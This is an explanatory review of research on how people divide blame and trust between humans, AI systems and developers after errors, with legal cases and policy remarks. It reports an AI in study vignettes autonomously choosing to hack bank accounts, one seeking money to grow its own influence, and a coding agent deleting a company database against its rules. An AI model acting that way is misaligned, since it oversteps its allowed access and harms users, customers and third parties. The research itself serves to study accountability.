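Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story rather than its grammar. In all five studies, someone breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. In the basic version, a user called Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself that hacking is the best way. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily or neither.

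The first study had 50 participants and used only the basic version. They gave the AI 78 points of blame and Brown 45. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned that someone had broken a norm.

The second study varied how much the AI decides. Brown orders it to break into the bank, makes the vague request from the basic version, or only tells it that he needs money for a political campaign. In the last case, the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and sets out to get some. The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The fifth study described the AI as two separate parts.

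| Who decided what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human sets goal and means, AI carries them out | 87 | 47 |
| Human sets the goal, AI picks the means | 50 | 74 |
| AI sets goal and means | 49 | 73 |
| AI sets goal and means, human carries them out | 87 | 57 |
| AI sets the goal, human picks the means | 94 | 26 |
| Human sets goal and means, AI described as two parts | 93 | 48 (language model), 50 (acting part) |
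| Human sets the goal, AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (acting part) |

When the AI chose the means, its blame rose by 26 points and Brown's fell by 37, far larger shifts than any in the Dr. A.I. study. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference, so the shift in blame depended on who chose the crime.

The drop in Brown's blame is difficult to attribute to the AI's autonomy alone. The story describes him as "a malicious user" who asks for a crime when he sets both the goal and the means, but his request is vague but innocent when he sets only the goal. He would deserve less blame in the second case even if he had been speaking to a human assistant. The rise in the AI's blame is easier to interpret, because the AI breaks into the same bank in both versions.

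Brown was also blamed. He got about 50 points even when he had only talked about his campaign and asked for nothing. Carro and Lagnado count this against the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which no human is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. Their results show that people still find a human to blame, but not whether that human deserves it, which is what philosophers who write about the gap mostly argue over.

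The role swap shows that people also hold humans to a higher standard. A human who followed an AI's order to hack got 87 points, while an AI that followed the same order from a human got 47. Whether giving the instruction or following it, the human got 20 to 40 points more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse an order and see an AI as more bound by it. However, they recruited the participants for the swapped stories separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

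#### Adding the developer

In the fourth study, participants also judged the company that developed the AI. In one story, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had never run the tests. Participants considered the company a major cause of the losses in both cases.

Their judgements of the AI hardly changed when the developer appeared, but they judged Brown more leniently. This leniency was clearest when the AI had chosen the means, even though in the new version of that story Brown had also left the system unsupervised.

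In the invoice case, this suggests that naming the supplier might reduce the clerk's blame more than the assistant's. The result is encouraging for people who don't want designers to be overlooked, and it also fits the agent view, since participants could hold an AI and its developer responsible together. But the developer in these stories was plainly negligent. A developer that had tested its product carefully might have drawn much less blame, and taken less of the blame off Brown.

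#### Splitting the AI into parts

An AI agent usually consists of a language model that plans and other software that acts on the plan. The fifth study described these parts separately. When Brown had ordered the hacking, the separate description made little difference to how much anyone was blamed. When the AI had picked the means, participants blamed the acting software more than the language model, and Brown's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system.

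This is close to an effect of wording, because Brown made the same request and the AI did the same thing in each case. People apparently blamed him less when the list of machine parts was longer, although the rating scales did not require them to divide a fixed amount of blame. This is a reason for caution about the whole-system view, which recommends listing many causes. A report that describes the search function, the language model and the email program might make the office manager's decision look less important, whether or not it was. The comparison is again between groups from separate studies, so it needs a direct test.

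All five studies also involve a deliberate crime, whereas the invoice error was an accident. The effects may well run in the same direction for ordinary mistakes, but there is no good reason to expect them to be the same size.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Greg Nyilasy and three colleagues, examines cases where it is unclear who decided what, as is common in real errors. Across four studies with 1,801 participants, people held a human more responsible for a mistake when that human's teammate was an AI rather than another person.

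In the first study, 302 people imagined working in a bank's loan department with either an AI system or a colleague as their teammate. In the scenario, customers complain of discrimination, and an internal audit finds the team responsible. Participants were not told which member made the mistake. They then moved a slider between themselves and their teammate to show who was more responsible. They assigned themselves 47.8 out of 100 points when the teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague.

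The later studies found larger differences, of about 9 to 14 points. In one, participants acted as outside observers and judged a bank employee. When the team had falsified customers' financial information, participants gave the employee about 65 points with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. When the team had only put the wrong file numbers on some applications, the figures were 65 and 54. The effect therefore also appears for routine clerical errors of the kind a printing firm might make.

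Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to perceived autonomy. Observers thought the employee had been freer to act than the AI, and the more they thought so, the more responsibility they gave the employee. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI teammate raised the employee's share, leaving the rest unexplained. Participants rated autonomy after responsibility, so some may have decided that the employee was at fault and then concluded that the employee must have had a choice.

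Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not make participants feel that their self-worth was under threat. They saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but this difference did not explain how they divided responsibility. Perceived mind played a bigger role in work by Minjoo Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, in which people who saw more mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. The results may differ because a teammate at a bank prompts people to think more about job rules and permissions than about mental abilities.

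In these results, people blame both the human and the AI, but the human's share is larger than in a team of two humans. In the first study, participants kept slightly less than half of the responsibility for themselves and gave the rest to the AI. Participants also disagreed far more about the AI. Most observers put the slider near the middle when both employees were human, but in the case of falsified information, their answers were about twice as spread out when the team included an AI.

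The slider also divided responsibility only between the two teammates, so participants could not assign any to the manager who created the team, the company that supplied the AI, or the bank. The study can show that a person looks more responsible when their teammate is an AI than when it is another human, but not whether the AI shields people higher up from blame.

The fourth study gives partial evidence on whether workers use an AI as an excuse. Participants gave themselves about 9 points less blame than they gave a stranger called Jo in the same position. The gap was almost the same when the colleague was human, so the AI did not make them more evasive. However, Nyilasy and colleagues cite Dong and Bocian, who found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for those of others. Participants also had nothing at stake when they imagined a mistake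 in a survey, and someone whose job is at risk may be quicker to blame the software.

### Why these results do not contradict each other

Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with its user, varied how much the AI decided, and found that people can blame the AI more than the user. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who works with an AI to a person who works with a colleague, and found that the person working with the AI is held more responsible. Both findings can be true because the comparisons are different. An employee's share can rise from 41 to 48 points while the AI still has more than half.

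The stories also give readers different information. Readers of the Zonda National Bank story learn that the AI decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. Those who read about the loan department learn only that the team made a mistake, so they have to guess who was free to act differently. Most seem to guess that the AI was following instructions and that the human could have stepped in.

A rough calculation supports the interpretation that people treat an AI whose role is unclear as one that carries out orders. When Carro and Lagnado's separate ratings are converted into shares of blame, the human's share is 65% when he dictated the means and 40% when the AI chose them. The observers of the loan department gave the employee about 65%. The scales and the errors are too different for this match to prove anything.

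A driving experiment cited by Nguyen and colleagues had a similar result. When a human and an automated system shared control of a car and both made an error, people blamed the automated system less. In driving experiments by Franklin and colleagues, however, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Those experiments compared an automated driver with a human driver and did not ask people to choose between two partners in the same car.

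Perceived autonomy therefore explains much of the evidence, though nobody has yet run the most direct test. A researcher could keep the loan department and the slider, but tell some participants that the AI had authority to set loan amounts by itself. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might then reverse.

For the printing firm, including the missing fact matters more than choosing the grammatical subject. A note that says "there was a billing error while the clerk was working with the assistant" would probably lead readers to blame the clerk. If the note adds that she typed only "Harlow" and the assistant selected Harlow Ltd, more of the blame should go to the assistant, even if the firm still calls it a tool.

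### A tool can share responsibility

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people still blame an AI when they regard it as a tool. In the main study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the driver and the system were responsible, from −100 to 100.

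When the car crashed, participants rated the AI system 47 points more responsible if it was active than if it was inactive, and the driver 28 points less responsible. They still held the driver much more responsible than the system. When the car avoided the crash, they gave the two about equal credit. Yet participants in every condition strongly agreed that the AI was a tool. Whether the system spoke to the driver or vibrated the steering wheel also made no difference, so a human-sounding voice cannot explain the result.

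In a follow-up study with 194 people, Longin and colleagues removed AI from the crash story and described an ordinary warning device instead. Participants did not assign this device any responsibility when it was active. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points, but the drop was not reliable in the main statistical analysis. People therefore clearly hold an AI warning system more responsible than an ordinary one, but it is less clear how much of the reduction in the driver's responsibility was due to AI and how much to receiving a warning at all.

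These studies compare an active system with an inactive one, and AI with other technology, but not two descriptions of the same AI. Still, they give reason to doubt that calling an AI a "tool" will shift all the blame to people, because participants already believed the system was a tool and still assigned it some of the blame.

Stuart and Kneer found a similar result with a robot that makes its own decision. They compared how people judged a human, a group and an AI-driven robot in the same situation. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the blame as relatively similar for all three, while Carro and Lagnado emphasise that the robot received less than the other two.

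People can blame a machine without placing less blame on the humans behind it. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people hold both developers and users responsible when a machine causes harm. The researchers distinguish people's attitudes to blaming a system from their judgements of the humans who designed or used it. Someone at the printing firm could blame the assistant for picking the wrong Harlow, and also blame the supplier for letting it guess and the office manager for switching off the confirmation step.

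## What follows when people blame a machine

If the printing firm blames the clerk for the Harlow invoice, she may get a warning or lose her job, but nothing comparable can happen to the AI billing assistant. This difference mattered little in the rating studies, where nobody had to act on the answers. In two other experiments, participants were asked to reward or punish someone, or to divide up fault that a victim's compensation would depend on.

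### A game about hiding behind machines

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers of its competitor Lufthansa noticed a sharp rise in fares, which Lufthansa blamed on its automated booking system. The head of Germany's Federal Cartel Office responded that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame by shifting it to machines.

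In the study, 149 participants at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was another person in the room for about half of the participants, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The researchers drew one answer at random, and the recipient got the bonus only if it was correct.

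Recipients could raise or cut the payment of whoever had made this choice by up to 40 units, worth €4. They set an amount for each possible case without knowing which had occurred.

| Group | Whose answer counted | Average reward after success | Average reward after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human substitute | The participant's own | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| Human substitute | Another person's | 20.9 | 8.3 |
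| Machine substitute | The participant's own | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| Machine substitute | The algorithm's | 27.0 | 13.0 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm got 4.4 units more than if they had made the mistake themselves (p = 0.041). Those who had delegated to a person got only 1 unit more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another human.

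The evidence for that contrast is weak. The study tested each group separately, not whether the machine's effect was larger than the human's. A rough calculation from the reported averages and p-values suggests that the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.2). Delegating to the algorithm also brought 3.2 units more after a success, so recipients may have approved of using a machine rather than excused its failure. The stakes were also small. On average, recipients rewarded even failures, and the advantage of delegating to the algorithm was worth 44 cents.

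Participants did not seem to delegate to avoid blame. When the substitute was a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, but this difference may also be due to chance. Those who thought they had made many mistakes delegated more often, which was sensible if they wanted the recipient to get the bonus. A manager who expects a decision to be unpopular has a stronger motive than these participants had to let software make it.

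### Where the machine's share of fault goes

Nobody in the game needed compensation. In a lawsuit somebody does, so any fault that jurors assign to an AI system has to go elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues tracked where it went in their experiment with 199 mock jurors, all of them Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. These participants first learned a simplified version of the legal test for negligence: a lack of reasonable care that foreseeably caused the harm. Each participant then judged two of four accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000:

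- *Fake kidnapping*: A fan clones an influencer's voice crying for help, using an AI tool and some older software, and shares the recordings online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
- *Weight-loss plan*: A man gives his friend an AI-written diet, including its warning about kidney conditions, and suggests fasting as well. The friend has a kidney condition, fasts anyway and ends up in hospital.
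- *Leaked manuscript*: An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains the system on it, other users retrieve long excerpts, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
- *Data loss*: A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes old files from a server that he shares with an electronics store. The store's owner ran the server and had ignored advice to make backups.

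Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, which in these stories had also developed the system. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 40% of judgements about the manuscript and 37% about the lost data, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. The researchers had written the last two stories so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

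Some participants treated the AI as fairly independent. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted important files without checking with anyone, and gave the company no separate blame. Another gave it 35%, but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. How much mind participants saw in the AI systems they used every day was at most weakly related to how much they blamed the AI.

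The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), participants increased the share of the user, the victim or both instead of shifting the AI's share only to the company. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage".

That figure assumes that the company should absorb all of the AI's share of the blame, which is debatable. It also counts a juror as leaking blame if they just removed the AI and kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions. When the researchers counted only increases beyond this rescaling, they found leakage in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). The extra blame went to the victim in 10 of these, to the user in 13 and to both in 3.

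Some participants may also have changed their answers because they reconsidered, which the study cannot rule out because no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers for each side and deliberate. The study did not compare agent wording with tool wording, so it cannot show whether a different description would have stopped participants from blaming the AI in the first place.

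#### A 15% share and its price

Three participants each began by assigning 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the author, 35% to the editor, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. After the researchers removed the AI, one participant gave its whole share to the company. Another scaled up everyone's share. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

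The author's compensation would depend on local law. Most rules reduce it by the victim's own share of fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full remaining amount from any defendant at fault, which matters if another can't pay. The table applies these rules to the three verdicts.

| New verdict (author / editor / company) | Both defendants can pay | Editor has no money, proportionate liability | Editor has no money, joint and several liability |
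|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 35 / 55 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 41 / 47 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 45 / 30 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

All three participants had agreed about the humans and the machine, yet the author could receive $55,000 or $30,000 depending on how they allocated the machine's 15%. Under contributory negligence, a stricter rule that still applies in a few places such as Maryland, the author would get nothing in any of these cases, because a victim with any fault cannot recover damages.

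Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether jurors would adjust their verdicts once they knew the financial consequences. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned the rules and saw a calculator that turned their percentages of fault into dollars. Some of these rules have a threshold at which a party owes everything or a victim gets nothing. Only 3.9% of the judgements under such rules crossed the threshold, compared with 2.3% among participants who had not learned about it. Those who crossed it usually gave a new reason and did not mention money. One raised the company's fault for the leak from 10% to exactly 51%, the level that would make it pay for the editor too. This participant assumed that the company had promised to keep the data safe, but the story contained no such promise.

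Because jurors rarely adjusted their verdicts, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who negligently deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect victims when the user cannot pay, but not when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements.

Under American law, an employer is generally liable for a human employee's share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. No such rule automatically transfers an AI system's share to the company that deploys it, even if the company calls the system an employee.

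### When a person absorbs the blame, and when the machine does

The editor's increased share is an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a nearby human takes the blame for a failure. She argues that this also protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Such cases show how a crumple zone works, but they don't show how common it is.

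In a 2020 experiment by Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, people chatted through a messaging app, in some cases with replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to the other person. According to Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado's summary in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, people could keep trusting their partner by blaming the chatbot for the misunderstanding.

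Qiao and colleagues examined whether using a machine also reduces blame for the people who built or recommended it. They asked 298 participants about a patient who harms herself a few hours after a session with a therapist recommended by a clinician. The therapist was either a human at a helpline or an AI. When the human therapist was uncaring, participants blamed him more than the clinician or the helpline's founder, who had trained him. When the AI was uncaring, they did not reliably blame it more than its developer or the clinician. Yet they blamed the AI and the human therapist about equally.

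An uncaring employee may therefore protect the boss from blame better than an uncaring AI does. This may be because participants thought the AI was less able to foresee the harm than either the human employee or the AI's developer. The study compares an AI with a human, and the lack of a reliable difference in blame between the AI and its developer does not prove that people blamed them equally.

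Together, these studies suggest that people are more likely to blame a machine when they can see that it made the choice, and when blaming it has no penalty and preserves a relationship. They are more likely to blame a nearby human if supervision was part of that person's job, or if somebody has to pay or answer for the harm. No experiment has varied all of these conditions together. Both outcomes could easily follow from the same invoice. Harlow & Sons may accept "the new system mixed up two names" from a clerk they have known for years. If they take their business elsewhere and the owner of the printing firm asks who lost the customer, the owner may blame the clerk, because the email was sent from the clerk's login.

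### What the law makes of "the AI did it"

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

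In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

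The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerns a chatbot that answered a question, not an agent that carried out a task. Still, calling the chatbot an agent probably would not have helped the airline, because the law often holds a party liable for what an agent says on its behalf. The tribunal also held the company responsible rather than whichever employee looked after the chatbot.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has come close to adopting the tool view as policy. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at an event in Austin in September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the records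 later showed that it was following instructions.

Brinsa mentions a coding agent that broke its written rules when it deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. He argues that people are responsible even then, because somebody chose the model, gave it access and decided which actions needed approval. This is a better argument than Ferguson's, which depends on the agent having obeyed.

Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, summarises Ferguson's message as accountability for "human operators". That phrase leaves open which people are responsible. At the printing firm, it could mean the supplier, the office manager or the clerk. Ferguson has opposed holding developers liable for everything their products do. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer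 reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson would hold the provider of such a tool liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer intended to use it illegally. The agency withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025.

His remarks in Austin are also not law, and Brinsa points out that no statute, rule or court decision supports them. Forkast cites a Congressional Research Service report from July 2026, which found no federal guidance specifically about AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. The FTC may soon have facts to apply its position to, since Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported in October that the agency planned to seek testimony from executives at leading AI developers.

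The European Union has gone further with new product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to products released from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective AI product will not have to prove that its maker was negligent, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be made to pay for all of it. A jury's urge to blame the machine would matter much less under such rules. However, the rules protect individuals and not businesses, so Harlow & Sons could not use them against the printing firm.

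### Firms have not settled it either

A court or regulator usually becomes involved only after serious harm. For everyday mistakes, the employer decides who is responsible, and many employers apparently have not decided. In October 2026 the Wharton School published its yearly survey of companies, the *2026 AI Adoption Report* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026). According to *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026), managers said it was unclear who should be responsible when things go wrong, even as their companies were giving AI systems more autonomy. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found similarly varied answers across several studies, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

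Workers also disagree about who is to blame when an AI agent fails. In a survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, 20% blamed the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, according to Startups Magazine. Another 39% said that nobody is responsible or that they didn't know. More workers blamed the end user than any other party, though end users often have little say in what the agent can do.

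## Does the name given to a system change trust after an error?

In three studies, Candrian and Scherer found that people kept more trust in an "AI" system than in an "algorithmic" one that had made the same error. A firm can call its billing assistant an algorithm, an AI or a member of the team without changing how it searches the customer list, but the name may affect whether the clerk who sent Harlow & Sons' invoice to Harlow Ltd lets it choose the addresses again.

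### One large error in twelve forecasts

In the first study, 286 online participants predicted the first-year grade averages of real college students. Half of them read that an "algorithmic" system, which follows fixed rules, would help them. The other half read that their help came from an "AI" system, which learns. The task had twelve rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Participants saw some facts about a student, along with the system's forecast.
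2. They made their own prediction.
3. They learned the student's actual grade average and how far off their prediction was.
4. They rated their confidence in the system's forecast from 0% to 100%.

Both groups received identical forecasts. These were almost perfect for the first five rounds, which gave participants time to get used to a good system. The forecast in round six was off by more than 20%, and those in the remaining six rounds were almost perfect again.

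The other two studies had the same structure, but participants predicted market prices from ten weeks of real data. The table shows average trust after the error.

| Study and task | Participants | Trust in the "AI" system | Trust in the "algorithmic" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: student grades | 286 | 67.1 | 57.1 |
| Study 2: both markets | 657 | 67.1 | 62.7 |
| Study 2: stocks only | about half | 66.5 | 59.4 |
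| Study 2: cryptocurrencies only | about half | 67.7 | 65.5 |
| Study 3: stocks | 561 | 64.7 | 60.2 |

The gap was ten points in the first study and about four and a half in the other two. In those two studies, the gap remained after Candrian and Scherer adjusted for each participant's trust in the round before the error. The label therefore seems to have affected how people reacted to the error as well as how much they trusted the system beforehand.

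Trust in the "AI" also recovered faster. In the first study, it rose by about 2.4 points a round, compared with 1.6 for the "algorithmic" system, although both were performing equally well. The difference was similar in the second study, which used stock forecasts.

### Why people gave the "AI" another chance

Candrian and Scherer base their explanation on Weiner's theory that people expect a failure to happen again if they attribute it to a lasting cause. After the last round of the first study, participants rated how likely a similar error was in future. Those with the "algorithmic" system thought it more likely, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. This fits the theory, since a program with fixed rules will presumably fail again in the same situation, while one that learns may not. The groups did not reliably differ in how much control they thought the system had over the cause.

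The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself. People who expected another error were less satisfied with the system, but the label changed satisfaction through this expectation by only about an eighth of a point out of seven. The analysis also used satisfaction ratings rather than trust ratings. Participants reported both their expectations and their satisfaction at the end, so some may have expected another error because they were already dissatisfied.

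If the explanation is right, people forgive the error because they believe the system will learn from it. But many AI systems do not learn from a mistake unless somebody changes their instructions, data or training. A clerk who hears that the billing assistant is an AI may wrongly assume that it has learned to tell the two Harlows apart.

### Difficult tasks and explained errors

People may also forgive a system more easily when the task was hard, because they can blame the task. The second study tested this by asking half of the participants to predict stocks and the other half to predict cryptocurrencies, whose prices are more erratic. The label made a clear difference of seven points with stocks, but the two-point difference with cryptocurrencies was unreliable.

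Candrian and Scherer conclude that difficulty removes the label's effect. However, their direct test of whether the trust gap differed between the two markets was inconclusive (p = 0.12). The evidence was somewhat stronger for satisfaction (p = 0.044). They also did not measure what participants thought caused the error, so the study cannot show that people blamed the market.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on how much the difficulty of the failed task matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents,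 and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The number of errors did matter, though perhaps less than it should have. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants saw, a try would have been worth about 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

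In Candrian and Scherer's third study, half of the participants received a short explanation of why the error had occurred. The explanation made no difference to trust immediately afterwards. Over the following rounds, trust in the "algorithmic" system rose by about 1.7 points a round with the explanation and 0.9 without it, but the explanation did not speed up recovery for the "AI". It closed the gap in satisfaction between the two systems.

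Candrian and Scherer therefore recommend explaining errors instead of "AI washing", or dishonestly calling software AI when it is not. Firms have a financial incentive to do the latter because companies known for AI raise 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other technology startups.

Explanations can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence and paid little attention to their content. When the system was wrong, people did best under the conditions they trusted least. Those explanations accompanied a system's predictions, whereas Candrian and Scherer's came after a known error, when people had more reason to read critically. Neither result covers apologies, which also raise the question of who accepts fault.

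### From forecasts to agents

The difference between a learning system and a rule-based one is similar to the difference between an agent and a tool, but not identical, because a rule-based program can act alone and a learning system may only make suggestions. Candrian and Scherer also gave participants a description of the system along with its name, and they acknowledge that the description may have caused the ten-point difference. A firm that changes only the name on its login screen may therefore not see the same effect.

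The article appeared in September 2023, before today's agents. In it, the system offered a forecast, the participant made the final prediction, and a bad forecast harmed nobody. An agent can also upset people by doing something they did not want it to do at all.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five everyday jobs, such as finding a payment deadline, planning two days of work and emailing a professor. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.1 out of 5, and the wish to approve the action first averaged 4.65. Students did not react the same way when the agent had to choose the right file for a graded assignment, although the stakes were higher, perhaps because they could check the answer before anything left the computer.

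Students regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they considered the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The sample was small and only one task involved sending something to another person, so the study cannot establish which feature of the email mattered. But it does suggest that a single trust score for "the AI" misses differences in trust between actions. The clerk might let the assistant draft every invoice but still want to see each address before it sends one.

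### Tool, teammate or superior officer

Role labels are closer to the distinction between agent and tool. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) compared employees who already saw an AI as a teammate with people who were only told that it was one, and the results differed.

They first surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each rated how much they considered one AI system a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw the system more as a teammate also saw more of a mind in it, and tended to find it more useful and trust it more. This is a correlation, and people may come to see software as a teammate because it has served them well.

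In a later experiment, 505 students imagined a new AI joining their team, described to some as a "tool" and to others as a "teammate". The word "teammate" made people see more agency in the AI, and those who saw more agency expected it to be more useful and trusted its competence more. But when Harris-Watson and colleagues held perceptions of mind constant, "teammate" made people expect the AI to be less useful and harder to work with, and made them less willing to use it. On two of these three measures, the opposing effects left no reliable overall difference.

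The negative effect of the "teammate" label did not appear consistently across the studies, and its cause is unknown. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, Harris-Watson suggests that employees may resist the term or feel that the organisation is devaluing them. An employer who announces an "AI teammate" will therefore not necessarily get the goodwill found among people who came to see AI as a teammate on their own. The imaginary AI in the experiment never made a mistake, so the results show only how a role label affects trust at the start. That trust might survive an error or make the disappointment worse.

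Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 people guide aircraft to safety in a computer game with help from six artificial teammates. Three had a human face and a spoken greeting, and three looked like machines. Each wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, while the player always had two. All six gave bad advice equally often.

Players were more likely to follow a human-like teammate than a machine-like one, and a one-star teammate than a three-star one. When the teammate was human-like, they blamed it about 0.6 points more on a seven-point scale if it had three stars rather than one. One player "expected more from 3-star agents", while another excused a low-ranking teammate as inexperienced. If a senior title raises expectations, people might lose less trust in an "AI intern" than in an "AI manager" after an error.

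The study is too weak to justify recommending job titles. Players did not rate the three-star teammates as more leader-like than the one-star teammates, so the stars may not have conveyed rank. The trust figures come from more than 8,000 decisions by only 31 people, and the analysis apparently treats each decision as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study also counts ignored advice as distrust, although a busy player may have missed it.

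Gall and Stanton also describe an earlier experiment in which people at first trusted a human-like adviser less than a computer, but lost less trust in it when it performed badly. If that holds more widely, making a system seem human would mainly affect how people respond to its failures.

People's emotional reactions to an error can differ from their trust. In an experiment with 250 people, *Blame games* (2025) found that errors by a human provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by an AI, whether the error was minor or serious. The experiment compared a machine with a person, not an agent with a tool. Its result does not contradict algorithm aversion, because Weiner traced moral reactions and expectations to different properties of a cause. The clerk could feel much angrier with a careless colleague than with the assistant, and still expect the assistant, not the colleague, to repeat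 the error.

### Favourable descriptions and major errors

A firm could also describe a system as highly competent without saying what kind of system it is. *Building Trust in AI* (2025), by Victoria Gonzalez, Laura Amo and Sanjukta Das Smith of the University at Buffalo, tested this approach with hypothetical workplace decisions. The researchers described an AI to more than 300 working adults, either as highly competent or in neutral terms, and then said it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors.

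Praise raised trust and made people more willing to act on the AI's output. It also made them more forgiving of small mistakes, according to *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025). After a major error, however, trust fell sharply, and Smith says that "no amount of positive framing can recover it". Manne's article gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how bad an error has to be to have this effect. Researchers also disagree about how much severity matters. Freel and colleagues (2025) cite some studies in which any noticeable error reduces trust by about the same amount, and others in which the damage depends on the context and on how easily people can detect the error.

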